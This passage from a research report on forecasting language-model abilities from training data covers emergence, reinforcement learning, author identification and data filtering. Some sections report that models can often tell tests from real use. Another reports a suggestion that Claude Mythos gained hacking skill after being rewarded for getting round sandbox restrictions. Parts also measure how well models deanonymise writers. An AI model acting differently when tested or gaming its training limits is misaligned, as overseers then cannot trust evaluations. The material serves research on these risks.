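Using only the 3-billion-weight model, they predicted the emergence point on all four tests to within 0.1 nats of loss. They then left out the strongest checkpoints to see how far ahead the method could predict. On MMLU, it still worked when the first model to show the ability had 4.3 times as much training computation as the best model in the fit. The factor was 3.9 for school mathematics, 2.3 for grammar and 1.9 for common sense. The mathematics figure may be partly luck, because one prediction that used stronger checkpoints missed. Using hinted tests, van Adrichem and colleagues could predict further ahead on school mathematics, with a factor of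 at least a thousand.

The method can also compare corpora. OpenLLaMA has two versions that differ only in their training text, and Snell and colleagues correctly predicted from the small models that the second version would begin to improve on MMLU before the first. A developer could therefore test a corpus on a small model even if that model cannot yet do the task. Snell and colleagues also forecast when Meta's Llama 2 would become able to do a hard programming test. The version with 70 billion weights solved only 0.16% of the problems, and they predicted that the ability would appear at about 325 billion weights, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. This forecast could not be checked because there was no larger Llama 2.

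Fine-tuning may bring out an ability the model already had, or it may speed up learning that had hardly begun. Snell and colleagues do not settle which it does. Success after fine-tuning on thousands of practice questions is weaker evidence of a latent ability than success after a change of prompt.

### Abilities that prompts cannot yet reach

Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, found an ability that formed well before ordinary prompts could bring it out. They studied image generators instead of language models, mostly using simple drawings in which they could control every property. In the main experiment, they trained a generator on large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, each labelled with a code for its size and colour. They then prompted it for a small blue circle, which was not in its training data.

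In some of the five training runs, the generator drew small blue circles correctly from the ordinary code after about 8,000 steps, but in the others it never did. After about 6,000 steps, however, the researchers could get small blue circles from every run, either by adjusting the model's internal numbers in the direction of "blue" or by entering an exaggerated blue in the code. Neither method worked earlier in training, so the interventions could not have supplied the ability. Chance therefore had little effect on when the ability formed but a large effect on whether the ordinary code could elicit it. Some differences between training runs of language models might have the same cause.

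The data also affected when the generator learned each concept. It learned colour sooner when the red and blue were further apart, and size sooner when the large and small circles differed more. Park and colleagues call this the concept signal, meaning how much the picture changes when the concept changes slightly. They could calculate it because they had written the program that drew the circles. Nobody has an equivalent program for web text, so the concept signal cannot yet be used to forecast a language model's abilities from its corpus alone.

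Their results on photographs of celebrities were similar. After 2 million training steps, a generator still could not produce images of women with hats from a plain prompt, but it did when the researchers adjusted its internal numbers.

*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that fixing only the first two tokens of a base model's answer can bring its reasoning close to that of the same model after reinforcement learning. Two tokens can hardly contain the solution to a problem, so most of the ability must already have been in the base model. Different opening tokens also changed how base models responded to safety-related requests, even when the openings looked much alike. A safety test that uses one opening may miss what the model would do after another.

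### Does reinforcement learning create abilities?

Reinforcement learning for reasoning usually rewards a model only for a correct final answer. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), by Yue and colleagues, started a dispute about this method. According to *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026), they found that models did better after reinforcement learning when they had one attempt per problem, but base models overtook them when both had hundreds. The base models could also solve nearly all the problems that the trained models could.

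An example shows how this can happen. Suppose a base model solves one problem in 5% of attempts and another in 2%, and reinforcement learning raises the success rate on the first to 90% but lowers it on the second to zero. With one attempt at each, the trained model solves 45% of problems on average and the base model 3.5%. With 200 attempts at each, the trained model solves 50% and the base model about 99%.

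*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 school mathematics problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The researchers sampled 64 answers to each problem from the base model, and it solved every problem at least once. Its average success rate on a single attempt was already 23.5%.

*What Outcome RL Buys* adds that some apparent gains come from finishing within the test's length limit. A base model that runs out of room scores zero even if its method was sound. The paper therefore counts a gain as new knowledge only if the base model finishes eight attempts and gets all of them wrong. Few gains pass this test, even though it is lenient, because a base model that solves a problem 5% of the time will still fail all eight attempts 66% of the time.

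The case that reinforcement learning creates new abilities rests on problems with many steps. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that it makes a model better at simple sub-tasks, which the model can then combine into solutions it could not produce before. Suppose a problem has ten steps and a base model gets each one right 30% of the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in 170,000 attempts, so a test with 1,000 attempts would almost always find no solution. If practice on easier problems raises its success rate per step to 90%, the model will solve the problem about 35% of the time. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025) also argues that models learn new skills by composing old ones, and *ProRL* (2025) argues that prolonged training expands the range of problems they can solve.

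Part of the dispute is over how rare a solution must be to count as absent, because a language model gives every sequence of tokens some probability and so, in a sense, already contains every solution. The evidence so far suggests that whether reinforcement learning adds abilities depends on the length of the training and the difficulty of the task. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* concludes that short training mostly brings out existing abilities, while sustained training can add modest improvements in reasoning. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), cites work by Zhang and colleagues for a similar view, that reinforcement learning makes the model more reliable where the base model already succeeds and may produce new behaviour near the limit of what the base model can do.

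A task that the base model occasionally solves is therefore a good candidate for quick improvement. It is much harder to predict whether the model will learn a task that it never solves in hundreds of attempts, because in a long training run it might learn easier tasks first and build on them.

### Checking and backtracking in the training text

The pretraining text can affect how much a model gains from reinforcement learning. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) gave the same reinforcement learning to two base models of about 3 billion weights, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 and Meta's Llama-3.2. The task was Countdown, in which players combine numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models were poor at the game at first, but after 250 training steps Qwen solved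 about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

Before this training, Qwen already checked its results, abandoned failing approaches, set intermediate goals and worked backwards from the target more often than Llama did. Even a Llama model with 70 billion weights rarely abandoned failing approaches, so making the model larger had not produced this habit.

Llama and Qwen differ in many ways besides these habits, so Gandhi and colleagues tried changing the habits directly. They fine-tuned Llama on worked Countdown puzzles that showed the habits, then repeated the reinforcement learning. Llama now did as well as Qwen or better. It improved just as much when the worked puzzles showed the same habits but all had wrong answers. Examples of the same length filled with meaningless tokens did not help, so the improvement did not come from longer answers.

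The next experiment is more useful for forecasting from a corpus. The researchers used a larger Qwen model to search 200,000 documents from collections of mathematical web text for the four habits, and found that checking and backtracking were rare. They then built two training sets of 8.3 million tokens each, one from documents that showed the habits and one from documents that hardly showed them, and used the same Qwen model to rewrite both in the same format. Llama trained on the first set improved about as much as Qwen during later reinforcement learning, while Llama trained on the second improved little.

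A base model trains on trillions of tokens, so 8.3 million is a tiny addition. A forecaster who counted only the amount of mathematics in the two sets would have missed the difference. Counting documents in which a writer checks a result or drops a failing approach would have been a better guide, and it doesn't require training a new model. But the researchers chose these habits after seeing that Qwen improved more, and they tested the idea on one game. Different habits may matter in other tasks, such as writing fiction, and a forecaster would have to know which ones to count.

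### The hacking skill of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic attributed the hacking skill of Claude Mythos Preview to general improvement rather than explicit training, both in the account by Carlini and colleagues and on the page for *Project Glasswing*, its programme to secure important software with the model. In *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026), the AI researcher Beren Millidge doubted that general improvement was the main cause and suspected that Anthropic had added reinforcement learning on cyberattacks. The model had improved far more at hacking than at most other things, which in Millidge's view usually means that developers targeted the skill. Hacking also suits reinforcement learning because a program can easily check whether an attack worked. Millidge had no inside information and called the argument highly speculative. *Is Mythos good at cyber because it kept hacking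 Anthropic's sandboxes* suggests that Anthropic trained the skill unintentionally, by rewarding shortcuts around restrictions during training. One reader replied that this might make a model more eager to hack without making it better at hacking.

Claude Opus 5, a later model, performs about as well on many general tests as Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5. In an announcement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic said it had intentionally avoided training Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks. Opus 5 still came close to Mythos 5 at finding flaws. In one test reported by the security company NeuralTrust, Opus 5 scored above zero on 79.4% of the programs, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5 and 38.5% for the previous Opus model. But Opus 5 remained far behind Mythos 5 at turning flaws into working attacks.

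This is good evidence that finding flaws can follow from general improvement. It is much weaker evidence about writing attacks, the skill that had jumped sharply in Mythos Preview. Targeted training could explain why Mythos 5 is ahead, but so could other differences between the models. Some developers also remove hacking material from the training data. Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview remains plausible but unproven.

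General improvement could produce a large jump, because gains on the separate steps of an attack multiply. The earlier model, Opus 4.6, already had some ability to write attacks. It succeeded twice in the Firefox test, but a test with only a few attempts would probably have missed this ability.

Even so, the timing of the jump would have been hard to predict. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests, most of which measure how well models write attacks, and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months). Carlini and colleagues recall that only a month before the announcement, Anthropic had written that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. The two successes suggested that a more reliable model might be able to write attacks, but they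 didn't indicate how large the improvement would be.

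## Inferring authors, circumstances and the model's own situation from text

A model that gets better at predicting text should also get better at working out who wrote it and why. Knowing that a forum comment comes from an Australian nurse makes its next word slightly easier to guess. Training rewards even small improvements in prediction, so it helps the model to infer the nurse's job and country from the earlier words. Experimenters call this ability truesight. *Quantifying Truesight With SAEs* defines it as inferring hidden properties of the process that produced a text, especially properties of its author. It proposes measuring truesight with sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal numbers into simpler features.

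### What a model gains by knowing the author

Suppose that a corpus contains equal amounts of text by two authors, Ann and Ben. Wherever either word would fit, Ann writes "however" 80% of the time and "but" 20%, while Ben does the reverse. A model that ignores authorship gives each word a probability of 0.5, so its average loss on these choices is ln 2, or 0.693 nats. If it knew the author, its average loss would be

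−(0.8 · ln 0.8 + 0.2 · ln 0.2) = 0.500 nats

Nobody tells the model who wrote a new text, but it can work this out from earlier choices and weight its prediction accordingly:

p("however") = 0.8 · p(Ann) + 0.2 · p(Ben)

Each "however" multiplies the odds in favour of Ann by four, and each "but" divides them by four. After one "however", the probability that Ann is the author is 0.8, and the probability of another "however" is 0.68. After two in a row, these rise to 0.94 and 0.76. Averaged over texts by both authors, the loss of an ideal predictor falls like this:

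| Earlier choices seen | Average loss on the next choice (nats) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.627 |
| 2 | 0.593 |
| 5 | 0.538 |
| 10 | 0.510 |
| Author known | 0.500 |

The sum has the same form as the one Xie and colleagues used to explain learning from the prompt, with authors in place of concepts. The ideal predictor identifies the author only to predict the next word.

Identifying an author takes more evidence when there are more candidates. Picking one out of a million equally likely authors takes about 20 bits, so a 125-word text would have to supply about one bit every six words. Topic, vocabulary and punctuation all contribute, which makes this rate easier to reach, and a prolific writer takes less evidence to identify because the starting odds are much better than one in a million.

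### From authors to other hidden causes

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) extends this reasoning from authors to the world in general. It compares a language model to a system that predicts what a camera will show next. The "camera" is the whole process that turns events into text in a corpus, and a model has to infer the events behind the text to predict it well. In one example, a text mentions that Evan Hubinger has left the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about him might infer that he wants to go home to his family, while one with the information that he grew up there might infer that there has been an earthquake.

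This suggests that a model will learn to infer any hidden variable that leaves traces in the text, if knowing the variable would lower the loss. With a labelled corpus, such as articles with bylines, a forecaster could estimate the gain from the corpus alone by comparing how well simple word statistics predict the text with and without the labels. *Quantifying Truesight With SAEs* proposes a related measurement of how much worse a trained model predicts when it is made to assume the wrong author. Its illustrative figure is a gain of 0.01 bits per character, which would be ten bits over a comment of 1,000 characters but probably only around 1% of the total loss.

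The forecast doesn't specify how precise the inference will be. Hubinger and colleagues expect diminishing returns, with a model representing a writer's immediate surroundings in more detail than distant events. Identifying the writer by name may also add little to a model's predictions once it has recognised, for example, a policy columnist who likes long asides. The name matters more on web pages where it follows the text, as in janus's prompt, because the model then has to predict the name itself.

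### Early reports of models naming authors

janus's test on GPT-4-base included a useful comparison. janus gave the model a second comment from the same discussion, by the AI researcher Beth Barnes. The probability of "gw" was now only 2.4%, so Gwern's own words had made his name about 35 times as probable. Barnes's words made "Beth" about 1,100 times as probable as Gwern's did, but this raised it only to 5.9%, behind three other names. In a weaker OpenAI model, davinci-002, each person's words made the right name only about four times as probable. Both comments were on the same post, so the general topic cannot explain these differences, although their particular points might.

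Kelsey Piper tested Claude Opus 4.7 and reported in The Argument that it recognised her from a school progress report, from a film review, though she has never published one, and from about 500 words of a fantasy novel. It could not identify friends who had published little under their own names, but sometimes named other people in their circle instead. One reader suggested that Claude had learned from the web that Piper likes to play this guessing game, which would make her a good guess for any text that sounded slightly like hers.

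Other writers then got similar results. According to FlowingData's *writing style as your digital fingerprint* (2026), Claude needed 1,132 words of an unpublished science fiction novel to identify the columnist Megan McArdle. In *Claude knows who you are* (2026), a writer who describes himself as one of the most minor internet personalities reports that Claude reliably identified him too. These cases make the reader's explanation less likely. They can't show how often Claude succeeds, because people it fails to recognise are less likely to write about it.

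### How often models succeed

In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues measured in November 2026 how often models could name the author of an anonymous text. One of the researchers, a former programme co-chair of the machine-learning conference ICML, had access to 15,136 anonymous reviews written for it in 2020 by 3,342 people. The reviews and their authorship had never been public, so no model could have memorised the answers. The models saw one review at a time, without web access or a list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right person for 55% of the reviews, Claude Opus 5.5 for 49%, Gemini 4 Argon for 38%, GPT-6.1 Sol for 22% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash for 5%. Lermen and colleagues, in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, study a different ability, because their AI agents can also search the web for evidence.

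Desai and colleagues also collected recent texts from the web, including Reddit comments and short stories. Fable 5.2's accuracy depended heavily on how much of a writer's work, or discussion of it, was likely to be online:

| Writer | Texts attributed correctly |
|---|---|
| Reddit user with no posts in that forum in the past year | 2% |
| Reddit user with 1–50 posts | 13% |
| Reddit user with more than 500 posts | 69% |
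| Fiction author without a profile on the book site Goodreads | 4% |
| Fiction author with 1,000–10,000 ratings | 50% |
| Fiction author with more than 10,000 ratings | 100% |

Counting names in a corpus was a much weaker predictor. For each ICML reviewer, the researchers counted how often the name appeared near that of a machine-learning conference in Dolma, an open corpus. This count had a correlation of only 0.31 with the share of the person's reviews that Fable 5.2 attributed correctly, though the number of papers the person had published did worse, at 0.13. Dolma is only a stand-in for Anthropic's corpus, and the count covers mentions of a person, whereas a model would need text by that person to learn their style.

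Asking a model how well it knew a person worked better. Fable 5.2 identified none of the reviews by people it rated as completely unfamiliar and 76% of those by people it rated as very familiar. On Reddit, Opus 5.5's ratings also predicted its success better than a user's posting activity did. But a forecaster can ask this question only of a model that already exists.

The hidden author can also be an AI. On one sample of documents, accuracy at telling human prose from AI prose rose from 55% for GPT-4o in 2024 to 94% for Fable 5.2, while AI-written text became far more common on the web. Fable 5.2 also named the right company for nearly all texts by models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. It named the exact model for only 64% of texts by three models released before mid-2025, and for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026. The newer models' styles also left traces in their texts,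 but Fable 5.2's training data presumably contained few examples linking those traces to the right names.

### Topic, explicit clues and style

A model can name a text's author without recognising the style. *Truesight*, a benchmark proposal, notes that the text may state the author's name, mention a revealing employer or place, or keep distinctive formatting. It suggests masking names, standardising the formatting and paraphrasing the text to see how much accuracy remains.

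In one of several such checks, Desai and colleagues tested how much Fable 5.2 relied on reviewers citing their own papers, an obvious clue to who they are. Among 1,559 published journal reviews, the model named the reviewer 80% of the time when the review included such a citation and 17% of the time when it did not. Only 106 reviews included one, so self-citation cannot explain most of the successes.

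To test the effect of topic, they gave Opus 5.5 five keywords from each of 34 recent papers and asked it to name two researchers who work on that problem. It named one of the paper's authors 12% of the time. This rose to 53% with the title and abstract, and to 76% with the full text, when it was asked who wrote the paper. Writing style may explain some of the last increase, but the full text also has more detail about the research and more references.

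Paraphrasing gives better evidence about style. After Gemini 4 Argon rewrote the texts to disguise their authors while keeping the meaning, accuracy on a separate set of private reviews fell from about 41% to about 15% for both models tested. Opus 5.5's accuracy fell only from 35% to 31% on research papers, and from 17% to 10% on Reddit. Wording therefore seems to matter a lot in reviews, while content matters most in papers and both probably contribute on Reddit. However, a paraphrase can also blur some of the content, which would make style look more important than it is.

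### Personal traits

Most people have not published enough for a model to know them by name, but their writing still contains clues about their lives. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) tested nine models on 520 Reddit profiles, asking for eight traits, including age, location, income and occupation. GPT-4's first guess was right 85.5% of the time. It was most accurate on sex, at 97.8%, and least accurate on income, at 62.5%. In one illustrative example, a writer complains about waiting for a "hook turn" at an intersection, and GPT-4 infers that they live in Melbourne, where drivers use this manoeuvre.

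Accuracy rose with size, from 51% for the 7-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 2 to 66% for the 70-billion-weight version. GPT-4 still did well after the researchers used a commercial tool to remove place names, ages, organisations and similar details. Its accuracy on location fell from 86% but was still about 55%, so subtler clues had remained in the text.

The researchers in this study read the profiles and used their own judgements as the correct answers, keeping only the ones they felt fairly sure about. The scores therefore measure agreement with careful human readers and leave out traits those readers could not detect.

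Self-reported traits are a harder test. In the essay study mentioned earlier, the writers had stated their own traits on a dating site. The OpenAI chat model identified their gender correctly 86% of the time, compared with about 50% if it had always guessed the more common answer. It identified sexual orientation correctly 67% of the time, but always guessing the most common answer would have been right 93% of the time. *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* (2023) compared GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's estimates of people's personalities with their own questionnaire results. The average correlation was 0.29, so the estimates explained less than a tenth of the variation.

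A simple version of the hidden-cause forecast would not predict these differences, since age and orientation also affect what people write. To predict them, the forecast would have to account for how strongly each trait affects the text and how much knowing the trait improves on predictions from the topic alone.

### Facts scattered over many documents

A hidden cause can also leave its traces across thousands of training documents, with none of them in the prompt. If a model draws the right conclusion at test time anyway, researchers call this out-of-context reasoning. Treutlein and colleagues demonstrated it in *Connecting the Dots* (2024). One of their experiments went like this:

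1. They chose a real city, such as Paris, and gave it a meaningless label, such as "City 50337".
2. They fine-tuned a GPT model on many short documents, each of which gave the distance between City 50337 and one known city. None of them said which city it was.
3. They then asked the model questions such as which country City 50337 is in. The prompt contained no distances, and the model had to answer without written reasoning.

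The model could often say that the city was Paris and answer further questions about it, even though no single document contained the answer. A distance of 5,800 kilometres from New York puts the city on a huge circle, a second distance leaves two possible points, and a third usually decides between them. A model could have memorised each distance separately, but one that has identified the city can also predict distances it has never seen. This is what we would expect from the hidden-cause argument. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, but the ability was unreliable, especially for small models and complicated patterns.

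Berglund and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, tested something closer to a model's knowledge of its own role. They fine-tuned models on descriptions of invented chatbots, such as one called Pangolin that answers in German, but included no examples of Pangolin's answers. They then gave the model an English question to answer as Pangolin, which required it to recall the description and reply in German. The models succeeded only when the training data contained many rewordings of each description, and larger models did better. A forecaster would therefore need to count how many different ways a corpus states a fact, as well as how often.

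### What models know about their own situation

The hidden-cause argument applies less directly to a model's knowledge of itself. Ann's habits affect the text she wrote, but a new model did not write its pretraining corpus, so knowing its own name or training schedule would hardly help it predict that text. The model can learn about AI systems in general from the corpus, but not which one it will be.

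The Situational Awareness Dataset (Laine et al., 2024) contains more than 13,000 questions in seven categories, which test, among other things, whether models know facts about themselves, recognise their own writing and can predict their own behaviour. All 16 models tested did better than chance, but even the best, Claude 3 Opus, was far behind people on some tasks. Chat models did better than base models on these questions but not on tests of general knowledge. Later training, in which developers tell a model that it is an AI assistant, therefore seems to matter a great deal, and a forecast based only on the pretraining corpus would leave it out.

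### Recognising a test

Whether a conversation is a test is a hidden variable, much like authorship. Exam questions, benchmarks and ordinary requests for help all appear on the web, and each has its own style. A model that can tell an exam from a chat will predict both better.

Needham and colleagues (2025) ran the first large measurement, in which nine models judged whether each of 1,000 transcripts came from a test or from real use. They scored the models by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random transcript from real use. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. The best model scored 0.83 overall, and the best score on transcripts of AI agents using tools over several steps was 0.95.

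*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) repeated this with 12 newer models and 746 transcripts. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and each company's most recent release did best. OpenAI's scores rose from 0.78 to 0.83 and Google's from 0.76 to 0.87. The examples of ordinary use came from public sources, which may differ from the private traffic that companies see. Many of the tests were short questions and answers, so models could have identified them by format alone.

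The judge models' ratings also depended partly on which AI had written the replies in a conversation. Every judge rated ordinary conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as less test-like than those with other models. The AI's identity explained about 11% of the variation in the ratings, when it should have explained none. Some apparent recognition of tests may therefore be recognition of writing style.

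Other researchers examine a model's activations instead of asking it questions. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) did this with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They averaged its activations over test-like prompts, subtracted the average over ordinary prompts, and scored new prompts along the resulting direction. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used similar probes on six models, and the probe in each model's best layer had an AUROC above 0.7.

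Researchers disagree about whether this internal signal grows with model size. Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion weights and reported that the signal grows with size according to a power law (*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*). They left out Alibaba's Qwen models, which did not fit the trend, because earlier work suggested that Qwen's training data included some benchmarks. They also used the best layer of each model, which slightly favours large models because these usually have more layers to choose from.

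*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) tested more sizes within each family and found no such law. In Qwen 2.5, the AUROC was 0.79 with 3 billion weights, 0.69 with 7 billion and 0.73 with 32 billion. In Google's Gemma 2, it fell steadily from 0.76 to 0.59 as model size increased. When Manek asked the models directly, the smallest Gemma classified 77% of the prompts correctly and the largest 51%. Two checks gave no sign that Qwen had memorised the questions.

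Size alone is therefore a poor predictor of this ability. Improvement across commercial releases looks more regular, but those models differ in training as well as size, and the evidence covers only two or three models from each company.

### Reversed facts and facts in two steps

Models sometimes fail to draw simple conclusions from their training data. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned models on invented facts of the form "A is B", such as that a certain person directed a certain film. The models could name the film when given the person, but when given the film, they were no more likely to name the right person than a random one. GPT-4 also had this problem with real facts. It correctly named a celebrity's mother 79% of the time, but named the celebrity when given the mother only 33% of the time. Models don't have this difficulty when the fact is in the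 prompt.

Training on "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" directly rewards a model for predicting her name after his, but not for predicting his name after hers. The order of the words should not matter if models simply stored what they had inferred about the world.

The order of text and name matters for author identification, because bylines usually come before an article, whereas a model identifying an author has to go from the text to the name. The web also contains examples in the useful order, such as signatures, biographical notes and quotations followed by a name, so a forecaster might do better to count these separately.

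An experiment by Desai and colleagues roughly compares the two directions. Given a Reddit username and the forum, Opus 5.5 wrote two comments in that user's style, then tried to name the user from each imitation. Among users it rated as familiar, it recognised at least one imitation for 45% of the 166 it had identified from real comments and 4% of the 219 it had not. The two kinds of knowledge are clearly correlated, but a model, like a person, can often recognise someone it cannot imitate convincingly.

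Combining two separately learned facts is also hard. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned models on pairs of invented facts in separate documents, such as who a person's spouse is and where that spouse was born. The models learned both facts, but when asked where the person's spouse was born, they did no better than chance unless they could write out the middle step. This result is compatible with the City 50337 experiment, because every document there changed what the model associated with the same label during training. To answer the spouse question without writing out the middle step, the model has to recall one fact and then use it to look up another in a single pass through its layers.

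Both weaknesses matter less in 2026 than when researchers first described them. Current models usually reason in writing before they answer, which puts the middle step into the context. They can also answer a reversed question by listing candidates and checking each one. Early in 2026, Ryan Greenblatt reported that recent models had become much better at answering two-step and even three-step questions about real facts without written reasoning. His result does not show that the problem with invented facts is gone, because the web may state some of the real combinations directly.

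Reasoning also helps models identify authors, mostly those who are slightly familiar to the model. When Desai and colleagues raised Fable 5.2's reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest, its accuracy rose from 8% to 38% on slightly familiar Reddit users and from zero to 8% on unfamiliar ones. It stayed near 90% on very familiar users.

### What is worth learning and when

The calculation for Ann and Ben describes an ideal predictor and does not include the model's size or the length of its training. It can show that inferring a hidden variable would improve prediction, but not when a real model will begin to infer it.

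One reason for delay is that the gain is small. Knowing the author reduces the loss by 0.193 nats per choice between "but" and "however". If such a choice comes up once every 50 words, that is about 0.004 nats per word. Grammar and common facts reduce the loss far more, so a model will probably learn those first. Another reason is that Ann's habits are useful only to a model that can tell when she is writing, and it recognises her by those habits. This is easier in real corpora that put her name at the top of her articles.

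When an ability appears depends a lot on the model, as the evidence on authorship shows. Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 31% of the Reddit comments, compared with 17% for Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released less than two months earlier. Anthropic may have changed the training data between these releases, but the text people had written on the web was mostly the same.

A forecaster might still predict the order in which models learn to infer different hidden variables. One could estimate how much knowing a writer's language, profession, age or name would reduce a model's loss, and expect the model to learn first the variables that reduce it most. The estimates require text labelled with each variable, so this works only for variables someone has already thought of. None of these studies ranked the hidden variables in a corpus this way and checked the ranking against a model's checkpoints.

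## Adding and removing documents to see what changes

Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did well on general tests in 2026 but lagged far behind American models at hacking. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that the training data might be the reason. K3 may have learned mostly from the outputs of Anthropic's Claude models, which would contain little about advanced hacking because Anthropic blocks requests for help with it. That could be true, but K3 differed from its competitors in many other ways, and nobody can tell from the data and scores alone which differences mattered.

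Document counts have the same weakness. A corpus with a lot of text about hacking probably also has a lot of computer code, and either could make a model good at hacking. To separate the two, researchers can train one model on the full corpus and another, with the same recipe, on the corpus without the hacking text. The experiments on grammar with filtered text worked this way. Researchers also have to replace what they remove, usually by repeating some of the remaining text, or the second model might do worse because it was trained on less text.

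Such experiments take a lot of computation. Each model in Tice, Radmard and colleagues' *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a processor made for AI, so the researchers could not repeat their runs to see how much the results vary by chance. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) varied the make-up of the pretraining data only in a small artificial setting, because a full series of runs with language models would have needed far too much computation. AI companies have enough computing power for such runs, but Stella Biderman, who has worked on one of these experiments, told Fortune in *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) that the companies reveal very little about their pretraining.

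### Estimating the effect without retraining

Influence functions, which Ruis and colleagues used to trace answers to documents, are a cheaper alternative. Suppose that training has found the weights that minimise the average loss over N documents. If one document z counted slightly more, the best weights would shift slightly, and so would anything that depends on them. Calculus gives the rate of change:

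influence of z on f = −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(z)

Here ℓ(z) is the loss on the document, and f is the quantity the researcher is studying, such as the loss on a particular answer. The symbol ∇ is the gradient, and H describes how sharply the average loss curves around its minimum. Removing a document lowers its weight in the average loss from 1/N to 0, so the estimated effect is the influence multiplied by −1/N.

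Suppose a model with a single weight learns the average of the numbers in its training data by minimising half the squared error. Trained on 2, 4 and 9, it settles at 5. Without the 9 it would settle at 3, but the influence estimate for that result is 5 − 4/3, or 3.67. The estimated change is in the right direction but too small, because the formula is accurate only for small changes to the data, and this one removes a third of it. With 1,000 numbers, removing one that is 4 above the average would lower the result by 0.004004, and the estimate would be 0.004.

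For a model with 7 billion weights, H would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so researchers have to approximate it. Barez and colleagues also cover other methods, including TracIn, which uses saved checkpoints to add up how much each step of training on one example helped with another. But datamodels require retraining the model on many random subsets of the data to estimate what each example contributes.

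An influence function describes small changes to an existing model. If researchers remove 8% of a corpus and retrain, they may get a quite different model, perhaps one without some attention component that the original had. It is therefore safer to use influence functions to find documents that seem to matter and then retrain without them, as Dai and colleagues did with grammar.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

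In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models from learning biological facts that could help someone make a weapon. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on about 550 billion tokens. The last 50 billion were used for midtraining, a late stage of pretraining with more carefully chosen text.

Their stronger filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a keyword list. This was about 8% of documents in the main stage and 9% in midtraining, many of them presumably harmless. In a milder version, a small language model reviewed the flagged midtraining documents and put the harmless ones back. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

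On the standard multiple-choice test for this kind of knowledge, always choosing the longest option gives the right answer 46% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a fill-in version, in which a model rates each possible answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on the fill-in version, with no apparent loss of general ability. Filtering also lowered multiple-choice scores, but by less than the best methods for suppressing knowledge after pretraining did.

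Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid those methods but had no effect on the filtered models. The filtered models also resisted relearning during up to 10,000 steps of training on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. This is good evidence that the knowledge was absent rather than latent.

The filtered models could still use such facts when they read them. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the models did well when the abstract was in the prompt. The filter had removed particular facts but not the ability to read a scientific text and answer questions about it.

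The researchers also added documents full of false biology. They expected this to suppress the knowledge further, but it did not, and it often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that the models became familiar enough with biological vocabulary to guess better on the tests. A forecaster who counted documents on the topic would have correctly predicted the rise, but for the wrong reason, since the documents contained no correct information to learn.

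A filter at Anthropic had a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used an automatic classifier to remove harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained models from scratch. Filtering cut the models' margin over guessing on a test of harmful knowledge by 33%, and they kept their useful abilities. But the margin was already small. A summary of the study gives accuracies of 33.7% before filtering and 30.8% after, so if guessing scores 25%, the margin fell from 8.7 points to 5.8.

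### Removing hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a much more capable version of K3. Because it planned to let anyone download the weights, Moonshot first removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company also trained a version without these cuts and compared the two on an in-house test of exploiting real software flaws. The uncut version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version 81%, while K3 had solved 33.3%.

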